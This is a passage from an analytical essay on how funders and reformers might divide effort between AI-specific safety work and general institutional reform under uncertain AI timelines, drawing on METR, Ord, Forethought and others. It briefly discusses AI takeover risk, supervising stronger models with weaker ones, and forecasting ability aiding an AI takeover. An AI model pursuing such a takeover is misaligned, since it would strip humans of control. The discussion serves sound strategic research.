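An evaluator can find a danger, but usually someone else has to act on it. In late November, Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. The company refused, though White (2026), writing on its behalf in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), in a letter with the same title, replied that commercial sensitivity is no reason to withhold the report from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for it by 11 December.

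A British select committee can formally demand papers, but it has few practical ways to make a foreign company comply. Better evaluators would not change this. If evaluators had an 80% chance of detecting a dangerous model, and the authorities had a 25% chance of acting well on a warning, the system would prevent harm 20% of the time. Perfect detection would raise this only to 25%, while doubling the chance of a good response would raise it to 40%.

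Parliamentary committees lack a secure way to read confidential evidence about AI. Parliament could give them one, which would be another targeted reform and much quicker than improving the whole legislature. But a law cannot make committee members understand the evidence or care about it. Whether they do depends partly on the quality of the legislature as a whole.

Nearcasting can also direct effort at the wrong problem. If people lose influence gradually while every model obeys its owner, evaluators looking for disobedient models will find little to report. A legislature that is good at noticing unexpected problems has a better chance of responding. General reform also affects who chooses the targets, because somebody has to decide which experts to believe about AI. Hanson's concern with meta-institutions applies here, since a small field whose members share employers and friends might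 agree on a mistaken picture of the danger.

These losses grow the longer advanced AI takes to arrive. If it arrives within three years, most general reforms would have come too late to correct a badly chosen target anyway. If it takes thirty years, a society that has built only what experts in 2026 thought it needed may have many evaluators but a legislature that still cannot use their reports.

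### What AI tools can already do

AI might also speed up reform. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a career profile first published in September 2025, favours two kinds of tool. Epistemic tools, such as fact-checkers and forecasting systems, help people find out what is true or likely to happen. Coordination tools help groups reach agreements and keep them. For example, a negotiation tool might test thousands of possible deals, and a verification tool might confirm that a rival is complying without revealing the rival's other secrets.

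80,000 Hours argues that work on these tools is worth doing even if companies would eventually build them, because useful products often arrive long after the technology makes them possible. It gives the example of mRNA vaccines, whose underlying technology researchers had proved in the mid-2000s, although the first covid-19 vaccines came only in late 2020. Demand will also vary, since traders will buy better forecasts of share prices but fewer customers will pay for forecasts of how a new law would affect the next generation. The profile suggests that a few hundred more people should work in the field, but does not recommend it as widely as more established areas.

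Forecasting has advanced furthest. AI systems took the top two places in the September 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, according to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026). No AI had won it before. Luck can decide a single contest, so a direct comparison with professionals is better evidence. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points in spring 2025.

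Metaculus scores forecasters using the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point lead means giving the true answer about 22% more probability than the opponent did, while a 0.26-point lead means giving it only about 0.25% more.

Officials could ask a bot hundreds of questions without assembling a panel, which makes good forecasts much easier to get. But they may still ignore the answers. The American intelligence agencies rarely used the accurate human forecasts they already had, and an analyst who resented a prediction market may resent a bot as well. The Metaculus questions also resolve within months, so the results provide little evidence about whether AI can predict how a voting system will change a country over decades, the problem Karnofsky raised in his second objection to general reform.

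AI can also help people correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a model that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 99% of them true. But the participants had agreed to take part in a study, and people who distrust AI might refuse to talk to such a model.

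*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, describes the best-known experiments on AI in negotiation. Small groups wrote down their opinions on political questions, and a model drafted a statement that the whole group might accept. Members criticised the draft and the model revised it. Across the experiments, which had 5,734 participants, people preferred the model's statement to one by a human mediator 56% of the time. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the study does not show that AI outperforms professionals. The groups also had nothing to lose by agreeing, unlike a union and an employer negotiating pay, who may understand each other perfectly and still disagree.

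In drafting and administration, AI could check whether a bill conflicts with existing laws or summarise thousands of responses to a public consultation. The evidence on whether this makes government faster is mixed. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2025) describes a three-month trial in which 20,000 British civil servants used an AI assistant and estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of a working day. The Department for Business and Trade found no evidence in its own pilot of the same assistant that the time saved had made staff more productive. Both trials took place in late 2024, and today's models are far more capable, but a tool can save people time without helping an organisation finish its work sooner.

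### How much of the reform lag AI could remove

Faster drafting shortens only the drafting stage of a reform. Suppose a ten-year reform needs two years to design and draft, three to win political support, three to build an organisation, and two for the first elections or budgets under the new rules. AI might cut design and drafting to a few months and halve the time needed to build the organisation. If the other stages took as long as before, the reform would still take 6.7 years. With a median wait of four years for advanced AI, the reform's chance of finishing before advanced AI arrives would rise from 18% to 31%.

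That is a useful gain, but AI may also shorten the time available for reform. Under a constant hazard, the chance of finishing in time depends on the ratio of the reform lag to the median wait for advanced AI. If AI cuts a ten-year reform to five years and also cuts the median wait from eight years to four, the chance stays at 42%. AI tools therefore improve the chance only if they speed up reform more than they speed up AI development.

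Government usually adopts AI more slowly than private companies do. In early 2025, private job advertisements in the United States were about four times as likely as public ones to be related to AI. The Defense Department accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, so most civilian agencies were doing little. The number of AI uses that civilian agencies disclosed more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, but several long-standing problems still slow adoption. Agencies struggle to match private-sector salaries for technical staff, buy software through slow procedures, and keep data in incompatible systems. Officials who try something new may also be blamed if it fails and get little reward if it works.

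Governments' slow adoption of AI tools matters for AI risk. Regulators may need these tools to check the safety claims of companies that use them everywhere, and a legislature without such tools may lose track of what companies and ministries are doing. Slow adoption now also makes rushed adoption later more likely. After a crisis, an agency might connect a powerful model to important systems before anyone has tested it properly.

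Many of the remedies would make adoption faster and safer. An agency with its own engineers can choose better products and notice when a model makes mistakes. Common data standards make AI more useful and help the agency control which data a model can access. Governments can also prepare for a late rush to adopt AI by training emergency teams of experts who could join an agency at short notice. These reforms are general because they improve many later decisions, but they require much less of politicians than futarchy does.

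### The three-year objection

The strategy of using AI to speed up reform depends on how much time passes between AI becoming good enough to make institutions much more competent and AI becoming dangerous enough to threaten humanity's survival. The objection is that large institutions would need about three years to change even with AI's help. If the interval is shorter than that, the help will come too late.

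Recent evidence gives this objection some force. Mowshowitz notes that a naive extrapolation from METR's study puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without much human help, less than a year away. If superintelligence has a one in three chance of arriving each year, Christiano's figure, a three-year reform that began today would have a 30% chance of finishing first. If the median wait for advanced AI is four years, the reform's chance would be 59%.

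The three-year figure is a guess, and may be too low for large institutions, since the fastest-improving countries took about twenty years to build a working bureaucracy. Smaller bodies can move much faster, as METR's three months at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute's first year show. A parliamentary committee with ten staff could start using AI to analyse company documents within weeks, without waiting for the rest of the government.

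The first date may also have passed for some purposes. Bots have forecast about as well as professionals since spring 2026, so a ministry that wants such forecasts can start now. If the agency in the earlier example waited two years for better tools before starting its three-year change, its chance of finishing before advanced AI would fall from 59% to 42%. An agency that has already sorted out its data, contracts and security can replace an old model with a better one fairly quickly.

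A very fast takeoff would still leave too little time for most of this work. If AI went from useful to uncontrollable in a few months, institutions could use only the tools and procedures they already had, and it would be too late to retrain a civil service. The objection is a good argument against waiting for AI to speed up slow reforms, but a weaker one against giving today's tools to the few bodies that will make the first decisions about AI.

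### Persuasion, dependence and concentrated power

A model that can talk people out of a conspiracy theory could also talk them into one. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in Britain and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A government or party that chose an AI adviser for its persuasiveness could therefore end up misinforming the public.

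80,000 Hours replies that few people have truly malicious aims and that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding or failures to coordinate. This is a reasonable defence of forecasting and negotiation tools, but it is weaker for persuasion tools, because ordinary election campaigns have a strong motive to persuade without being malicious. Fact-checking tools seem safer, particularly if they show their sources and rival parties can test them for bias.

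Some of these tools could also make AI more dangerous. Better forecasting may help an AI system plan, which is one of the abilities that would make a takeover easier. 80,000 Hours thinks the field has a tiny effect on the overall pace of AI compared with the billions that companies already invest, and it recommends building tools that add little to dangerous abilities. The comparison with total investment is convincing, but it would not excuse a project that made a specific breakthrough in planning.

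Dependence on AI is harder to notice. An agency that lets a model do its analysis for years may lose the staff who could tell when the model is wrong. Agencies that use the same model may also make the same mistakes. If ten agencies judge a question independently and each has a 5% chance of making a serious error, there is almost no chance that all ten will make it, but that chance rises to 5% if they all follow one model with the same error rate.

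The suppliers would gain influence too, because a ministry that cannot work without a company's model will find it hard to regulate that company. Even evaluators face a mild version of this problem. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic gave METR free use of AI for its study, and METR used it mostly to analyse data about Anthropic. Using several suppliers and keeping enough expert staff to check important results by hand would reduce the danger, though both would cost money and use up some of the time AI saved.

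AI tools could also shift power within a government. If a president's office can analyse every agency's work in a day while the legislature still relies on a few overworked researchers, the president will gain an advantage without breaking any law. In an extreme case, better planning and coordination could help a small group seize power. 80,000 Hours recommends making the tools widely available and helping important institutions use them. Public access alone may not be enough, because AI companies have internal models that nobody else can use. Legislatures, courts and auditors should be among the first to receive help with adopting AI, so that they do not fall further behind the people they oversee.

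## How to divide effort when the arrival date is uncertain

A funder who doesn't know when advanced AI will arrive can still compare ways of spending money. For each possible arrival date, the funder estimates how likely the date is and how much leverage the option would have, meaning the expected good that a unit of effort does if AI arrives then. Adding up the products gives the option's overall value:

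value of an option = sum over arrival dates of (chance of that date × leverage if AI arrives then)

This sum equals the chance that a reform matures before AI arrives if leverage is one for arrival dates after the reform matures and zero for earlier dates.

### An illustrative example

Suppose advanced AI may arrive early (within three years), in the middle (in three to ten years) or late (after ten years). The leverage figures here are invented.

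| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-specific work | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| General reform | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |

AI-specific work, such as alignment research and targeted institutional work, does less good if AI arrives late, because more people will be working on it by then and today's methods may be out of date. General reform does nothing within three years, but it can improve a great many decisions if it has more than ten years to take effect.

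On an even forecast, with a 30% chance of early arrival, 40% of middle and 30% of late, AI-specific work is worth 0.3 + 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.63, and reform is worth 0 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.80. On an early-leaning forecast of 60%, 30% and 10%, AI-specific work is worth 0.81 and reform only 0.35. The ranking reverses because the forecast changed, while the assumed value of each kind of work for each arrival date stayed the same.

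On the even forecast, three-quarters of reform's value comes from late arrival, so the estimate of 2 for its late leverage deserves the most scrutiny. Reform stays ahead on that forecast if its late leverage is above about 1.4, but on the early-leaning forecast that leverage would need to be above 6.6.

Leverage also has to include the chance of failure. If the figures covered only reforms that legislators adopt and keep, and half of all campaigns failed, reform's value on the even forecast would drop to 0.40. Karnofsky's doubt about predicting the effects of general reforms applies most to the late figure.

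### Toby Ord's case for broad timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, argues in *Broad Timelines* that people should spread their probabilities over a wide range of dates. Experts disagree, and anyone who adopts a narrow range has to assume that many equally well-informed people are wrong. Individual experts are often unsure too. When Ord's essay appeared in March 2026, Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AI early, put a 28% chance on AI arriving during the current American presidential term, 35% on the next term, 13% on the one after and 24% on later dates. A reformer who planned only for the most likely term would ignore other dates to which Kokotajlo gave a combined 65% chance.

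Ord's median estimate is 2038 for the arrival of AI that has doubled the pace of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned. His 80% interval runs from about three years to a hundred.

A broad forecast can give some experts more weight than others. A ten-year reform has a 2% chance of finishing in time under the earliest forecast and a 75% chance under the latest. Trusting both equally puts the chance at just under 40%, while trusting the early forecast four times as much puts it at 17%. Recent evidence justifies leaning towards the early forecasts, especially since METR published its study of Anthropic after Ord gave his median. But the early forecasts have shifted too much within a year for anyone to be certain of them.

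Ord applies this reasoning to slow projects such as books, which take about five years to plan, write, publish and have an influence. He gives advanced AI about a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so a book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. In a July interview summarised in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord allowed that a five-year project might lose as much as half its value, but he thought that having 10 or 100 times the impact of the alternatives would easily make up for this.

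The loss is larger under the earliest forecasts. If superintelligence has a one in three chance of arriving each year, a five-year project loses 87% of its expected value and must do 7.6 times as much good as immediate work to match it. Ord's tenfold project would still do more good than immediate work, but few reformers can show that their project is ten times as good as the alternatives. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time once they allow for AI.

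If AI arrives late, the world will also be different by then. Ord expects that by 2035 different companies may lead the field, China may make its own advanced chips, and high unemployment may have changed what voters want from AI policy. He told Wiblin that starting a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if AI were two years away, but might be the most important project of all if it were ten years away. Reforms that depend on the people now in office therefore matter less if AI arrives late than their present prospects suggest.

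### Forethought's comparison of 2027, 2035 and 2045

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) is the most detailed attempt to estimate how leverage varies with the arrival date. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its note compares three scenarios for the full automation of AI research, leaving aside how likely each date is.

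| Automated by the end of | The world at that point |
|---|---|
| 2027 | A leading American company probably gets there first. Takeoff is fast, governments use little AI, and no binding international agreements exist. |
| 2035 | The United States probably leads, perhaps through a new company or a government project. Society has had a decade to get used to AI at today's level or higher. |
| 2045 | China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Takeoff is slower, and researchers have had 20 more years to work out a strategy. |

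People can improve the long-run future in two ways in this framework:

- takeover impact = reduction in the chance of an AI takeover × value of the future if there is no takeover
- trajectory impact = improvement in the value of a future without takeover × chance of avoiding takeover

Preventing a takeover is worth more if the future it saves is good, and improving the future is worth more if humanity is likely to keep control of it. General reform mostly aims to improve the future, which is called trajectory impact. Forethought's examples of this are preventing coups that use AI and improving how society forms its beliefs.

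The note estimates that the future without a takeover is worth 30–50% more if AI research is automated in 2035 than in 2027. The later date gives institutions more warning and knowledge, and probably a slower takeoff in which they can use AI to help solve problems. The estimate for 2035 is also 55–90% higher than for 2045. By 2045, authoritarian governments may have more influence over AI, and the world will have faced the risk of engineered pandemics and great-power war for longer.

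By these figures, someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should focus on the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce the risk in it by more than 1.3 to 1.5 points. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once probably meet this condition, because few people can do such work and there would be no time to train more.

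Funders probably do not meet it. Money is hard to spend well in a hurry. By 2035, new organisations will have had time to grow, and funders may be able to pay for AI systems to do safety research. According to the note, the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow two- to sixfold between 2027 and 2035.

For trajectory impact, Forethought tentatively favours 2045. It expects a later arrival to raise the chance of avoiding a takeover, because more people would be working on safety and a slower takeoff would let developers use weaker, trusted models to supervise stronger ones. However, today's models learn from human writing and may be unusually easy to align, while a later kind of AI might not be. Forethought is undecided about whether people could improve the future more in a late scenario. They would understand the problems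 better, but people worried about AI safety would probably have less influence over AI developers.

### The assumptions behind the estimate

The 30–50% figure comes from an appendix in which two people, Mia and Will, each estimated four probabilities for each date. Each probability is conditional on there being no AI takeover and on the outcomes in the rows above it having gone well. Multiplying the four gives the value of the future, where 1 is a near-best future.

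| Mia's estimate / Will's estimate | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| People reflect well and strike good bargains | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
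| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Most of the advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes from the rows about values and reflection. If those rows were the same for both dates, the advantage would shrink from 29% to 4% on Mia's figures and from 54% to 6% on Will's. The estimates in those rows are also among the least certain. Mia calls the numbers in both "illegible guesses", and Will feels particularly unsure about reflection.

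Forethought says the 2027 future is worse mainly because of extreme concentration of power. Its own row contributes little, but concentrated power also affects the values row, because the fewer people hold power, the less likely any of them is to have good values.

The comparison with 2045 depends heavily on China. Mia gives China a 10% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over every rival if AI research is automated in 2027, 30% in 2035 and 50% in 2045. She assumes that such an advantage would lead to extreme concentration of power about half the time. The note gives reasons for expecting China to catch up, including its ability to expand industrial production quickly, but a reader who expected the American lead to last would rate the 2045 future more highly.

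Mia's calculation also contains an arithmetic error. The four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not the published 0.14, so on those estimates the 2035 future is worth 75% more than the 2045 one, not 93%. The correction does not change the ranking of the dates.

Forethought calls the work a rough research note and says it could easily have ranked 2027 first if it had made the estimates on a different day. It considers the framework more important than the numbers.

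Mia and Will agree roughly on how the dates compare but differ by a factor of four on how good the 2035 future would be. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 80%, Mia's figure implies that raising the value of the future by one percentage point does three times as much good as cutting takeover risk by one point. Will's figure implies that it does twelve times as much. Whichever date comes out ahead, someone who expects a disappointing future even without a takeover therefore has more reason to work on institutions, provided that reform can improve that future with reasonable effort.

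The weight given to each date should also depend on its probability. Someone who thinks 2027 is twice as likely as 2035 should give 2027 more weight even on Will's figures, because doubling the probability outweighs a 54% difference in value.

### When the important decisions will be made

Multiplier argues that planners should ask when people will make the most important decisions about AI, rather than when AI will reach some level of ability. Some of these decisions have probably been made already. Others will come after advanced AI arrives, if humans are still in control and have to choose how to use it.

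The blogger takes AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rough figures for how the importance of decisions is spread over time and multiplies them by guesses about leverage. The blogger gives early work extra weight because fewer people are doing it now and because it is easier to target when the leading companies and techniques are known.

| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage multiplier | Share after weighting |
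|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–32 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–36 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Multiplier applies this to someone considering a two-year master's degree in public policy, starting in January 2027. The degree would make them 40% more effective until the end of 2036 and make no difference after that. If they assume AI arrives at the end of 2033, five years of work with the degree would achieve exactly as much as seven years without it.

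Weighting decisions by importance slightly favours the degree. Without the degree, the student is at work for 60% of the important decisions. With it, the student is at work for only 45% but is 1.4 times as effective, which is equivalent to 63%. After the leverage weighting, the figures are 87% without the degree and 61% with it, so the student should start work now.

The answer depends almost entirely on the multiplier for the years before 2029. If it is above 1.2, the degree is the worse choice. The blogger adapted the multipliers from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and accepts that they may be "totally wrong".

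On Greenblatt's figures, a reform that matures at the end of 2036 could still affect 40% of what matters, even if AI research has been automated long before. Weighting for leverage multiplies this by one-third, which reduces it to 13%. But that multiplier fits general reform poorly. It reflects the expectation that AI safety will be more crowded later and that today's researchers cannot foresee what later AI will look like. A court or an electoral system that works well in 2037 does not become less useful because more people have taken up alignment research. Leverage depends on both the option and the date, so each option needs its own estimates.

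### From a ranking to a division

The totals in the illustrative example rank two options, but a funder rarely has to give everything to the better one. The first people to work on a problem usually take the best opportunities, so each further unit of effort achieves less. A simple assumption is that results grow with the square root of effort, so doubling the results takes four times the effort.

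Let A be the value of AI-specific work, R the value of reform, and x the share of effort that goes to reform. The total good done is A√(1 − x) + R√x, which is greatest when x = R²/(A² + R²). On the even forecast, the best share for reform is 0.64/(0.40 + 0.64), or about 62%.

| Forecast | Early / middle / late | AI-specific work | Reform | Best share for reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 30% / 40% / 30% | 0.63 | 0.80 | 62% |
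| Early-leaning | 60% / 30% / 10% | 0.81 | 0.35 | 16% |
| One in three each year | 70% / 28% / 2% | 0.88 | 0.17 | 4% |
| Constant hazard, median in 24 years | 8% / 17% / 75% | 0.41 | 1.58 | 94% |

The bottom two rows use the ends of the range of real forecasts, Christiano's estimate for superintelligence and the expert panel's median of 2050. Reform's share rises from almost nothing under the first to almost everything under the second. A funder torn between them should average the probabilities before working out the split. A funder who trusts both equally would give reform 65%. One who trusts the early forecast four times as much would still give it 25%, because reform would do so much good in the unlikely event of a late arrival.

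Moderate mistakes do less harm than these differences suggest. If the even forecast is right and the funder gives reform the 16% share that suits the early-leaning forecast, they lose about 12% of the good they could have done. If they gave reform nothing, they would lose 38%.

The assumption that results grow with the square root of effort is itself a guess. If quadrupling the effort tripled the results instead of doubling them, reform's best share on the early-leaning forecast would fall from 16% to under 2%. Some campaigns also need a minimum amount of money to work. Half the money needed for a ballot measure may achieve nothing, in which case a small funder would do better to pay for one campaign in full than to split its money between two causes.

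### What other people are already doing

The best split is of everyone's combined effort, so a funder has to consider what others already support. Suppose other donors spend $90 million on AI-specific work and $10 million on general reform, and a new funder arrives with $10 million. Under the early-leaning forecast, reform should get 16% of the combined $110 million, or about $17 million. The new funder should give about $7 million to reform, even though most of the combined money should go to AI. If the others were already spending $20 million of their $100 million on reform, the new funder should give reform nothing.

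*Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* describes what happens when funders skip this step. Suppose they all share the same correct belief about timelines. If each funds the few projects at the top of the same list, fast projects get more money than they can use and slow ones get none. People then stop proposing slow projects because they don't expect funding, and funders see no good ones to support. The essay's median arrival date of around 2075 now looks far too late, but the argument works for any forecast that leaves some chance of late arrival.

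People disagree about whether this has happened. Ord suspects that governments do too little to prepare for early arrival, while people who already work on AI risk do too little work that needs five or more years. The blogger at Multiplier thinks the AI safety field's division of effort may be about right. Neither has a count of who is working on what, and Ord admits that the full range of work is hard to see.

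Spending on general institutional reform is even harder to count. Universities, civil services and political parties already spend a great deal on improving government, so a new donor to a well-known cause may add little. Prediction markets and new electoral systems have fewer backers. A funder should estimate how neglected each particular reform is, since a single figure for all institutional work would combine well-funded projects with neglected ones.

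### Personal fit and work that cannot wait

Individuals can multiply each option's value by how good they are at it. On the early-leaning forecast, AI-specific work is worth 2.3 times as much as reform to someone equally good at both. A constitutional lawyer who would be three times as productive in reform as in AI-specific work should therefore choose reform. If AI has a one in three chance of arriving each year, the lawyer would need to be five times as productive in reform to make the same choice.

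Some people, such as a 16-year-old, can do little about an AI system that a company finishes next year. The *Views* essay advises them to stop worrying about it and work on something that helps in 20 or 50 years. Similarly, Ord told Wiblin he thinks people with a rare chance to build an institution or rise to a senior post over a decade should take it, while those who can achieve something now should carry on. A community needs somebody preparing for each plausible date, but one person doesn't have to prepare for all of them.

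A funder can also divide effort over time, for example by spending three years on AI-specific work and turning to reform only if advanced AI has not arrived by then. If the median wait for AI is twelve years, delaying a ten-year reform by three years lowers its chance of finishing in time from 56% to 47%. In return, the funder can put all its effort into AI-specific work during the years when that work has the most leverage.

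This works only for reforms that will still be possible later. A government writes the founding rules of a new regulator once, and changing them afterwards means persuading people who already benefit from them. Projects whose early success drives later growth also lose a lot by starting late. In 2009, Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. More than 10,000 people had joined by 2026. Starting three years later would probably have lost it more members than joined in its first three years.

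Ord doubts that the arrival date will become clearer until events are already under way, by which time only blunt responses will be possible. A funder who postpones slow work in the hope of a clearer date should therefore decide in advance when to reconsider it, instead of waiting for experts to agree.

Early work is sometimes still useful if advanced AI arrives later than expected. Forethought points out that people who gather to work on urgent risks form a research community that can later work on other problems.

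### Trades between people with different timelines

People who disagree about the date may benefit from swapping work. kaseyshibayama's *Timeline Swapping* describes Alice, an experienced machine-learning researcher who expects the critical period in 20 to 30 years, so she spends much of her time building a community. Bob is new to the field and thinks the critical period has begun, so he takes a job that uses his few skills now but teaches him little. If they swapped, Alice would do urgent research that Bob cannot do, and Bob would prepare for a later date. Each would then be doing work that the other, by their own forecast, considers more valuable than what they had been doing themselves.

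kokotajlod (2020), in *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines?*, proposed something similar with hours of work. (The name belongs to Daniel Kokotajlo, later an author of *AI 2027*.) Someone with longer timelines would spend part of their working hours for five years on projects he chose, and he would then spend the same share of his hours on their projects for the rest of his life. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, said he would refuse. He expected to have 10 to 100 times less impact on research that he did not himself find promising, and he thought the same would be true of Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo accepted the criticism.

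Money is easier to trade than labour because workers need to believe in the project. Suppose a reform donor thinks there is a 10% chance that AI arrives by 2030, and an AI safety donor thinks the chance is 80%. The reform donor gives $1 million to AI safety now, and in return the AI safety donor agrees to give a larger sum to reform if AI has not arrived by 2030. Leaving interest aside, the reform donor expects to gain from any repayment above about $1.1 million, and the AI safety donor expects to gain from any below $5 million.

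*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us* describes a bet along these lines. In 2024, its author, Vasco, gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. Colbourn, who thought AI might well cause human extinction within a few years, agreed to pay Vasco €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. Vasco plans to pass the money to an animal welfare charity.

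Commenters objected that Colbourn could have borrowed more cheaply. Doubling €10,000 in three years and eight months means paying interest of about 21% a year on top of inflation. Colbourn answered that banks would not lend to him without a steady income, though he could get loans backed by cryptocurrency at about 10%. He also said that he mainly wanted to show publicly how seriously he took the danger. The bet is therefore weak evidence that such trades are good value, because he accepted its terms partly for publicity.

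Enforcing a contract is harder than agreeing on a price. Colbourn had heard that a contract secured on his house would probably not hold up in court, so Vasco had to rely on Colbourn's reputation. Someone who expects the world to end also has little reason to set aside money for repayment.

For a reformer, the greater drawback is the delay. A donor who lends money to AI safety until 2030 cannot spend it on a reform that has to begin in 2027. Lending suits donors whose work can wait, or who have not yet found a reform worth supporting.

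Donors also have to make any such deal before they know when advanced AI will arrive. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some mutually beneficial agreements about the world after advanced AI depend on shared uncertainty, so people must make them before they learn how things will turn out. Timeline trades depend on disagreement instead, and the reform donor has no reason to lend once both donors can see that AI is a year away.

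### Choosing the timeline that suits one's work

When the arrival date of advanced AI is very uncertain, people can believe whichever date is convenient. Someone who has spent ten years on voting reform can cite the panel that expects it in 2050, and someone who has just joined an AI safety organisation can cite a forecast for 2027. Both forecasts come from serious researchers, so neither person has to say anything false. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as before, because the experts agree that it may not erupt.

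Fear of regret can also distort the choice. Ord told Wiblin that people imagine feeling like a "chump" if AI arrives just before a long project is finished. The project may still have been the best choice on the evidence they had. A reformer could regret spending three hurried years on AI and then facing another thirty with the same poor institutions, but people seem to picture that outcome less often.

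One safeguard is for reformers to work out what their plan assumes about arrival dates, and to base a career on it only if they would bet on that assumption. In the illustrative example, with the chance of middle arrival fixed at 30%, reform is the better single choice only if the chance of late arrival is above 27%. Ord's forecast easily meets this condition because his median is more than ten years away. A forecast that gives superintelligence a one in three chance of arriving each year falls far short of it.

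The leverage figures need the same scrutiny, because someone who estimates the probabilities honestly can still get the answer they want by raising reform's late leverage from 2 to 7. A colleague with no stake in the reform could estimate that figure from the record of similar campaigns, including failed ones, before seeing how it affects the total.
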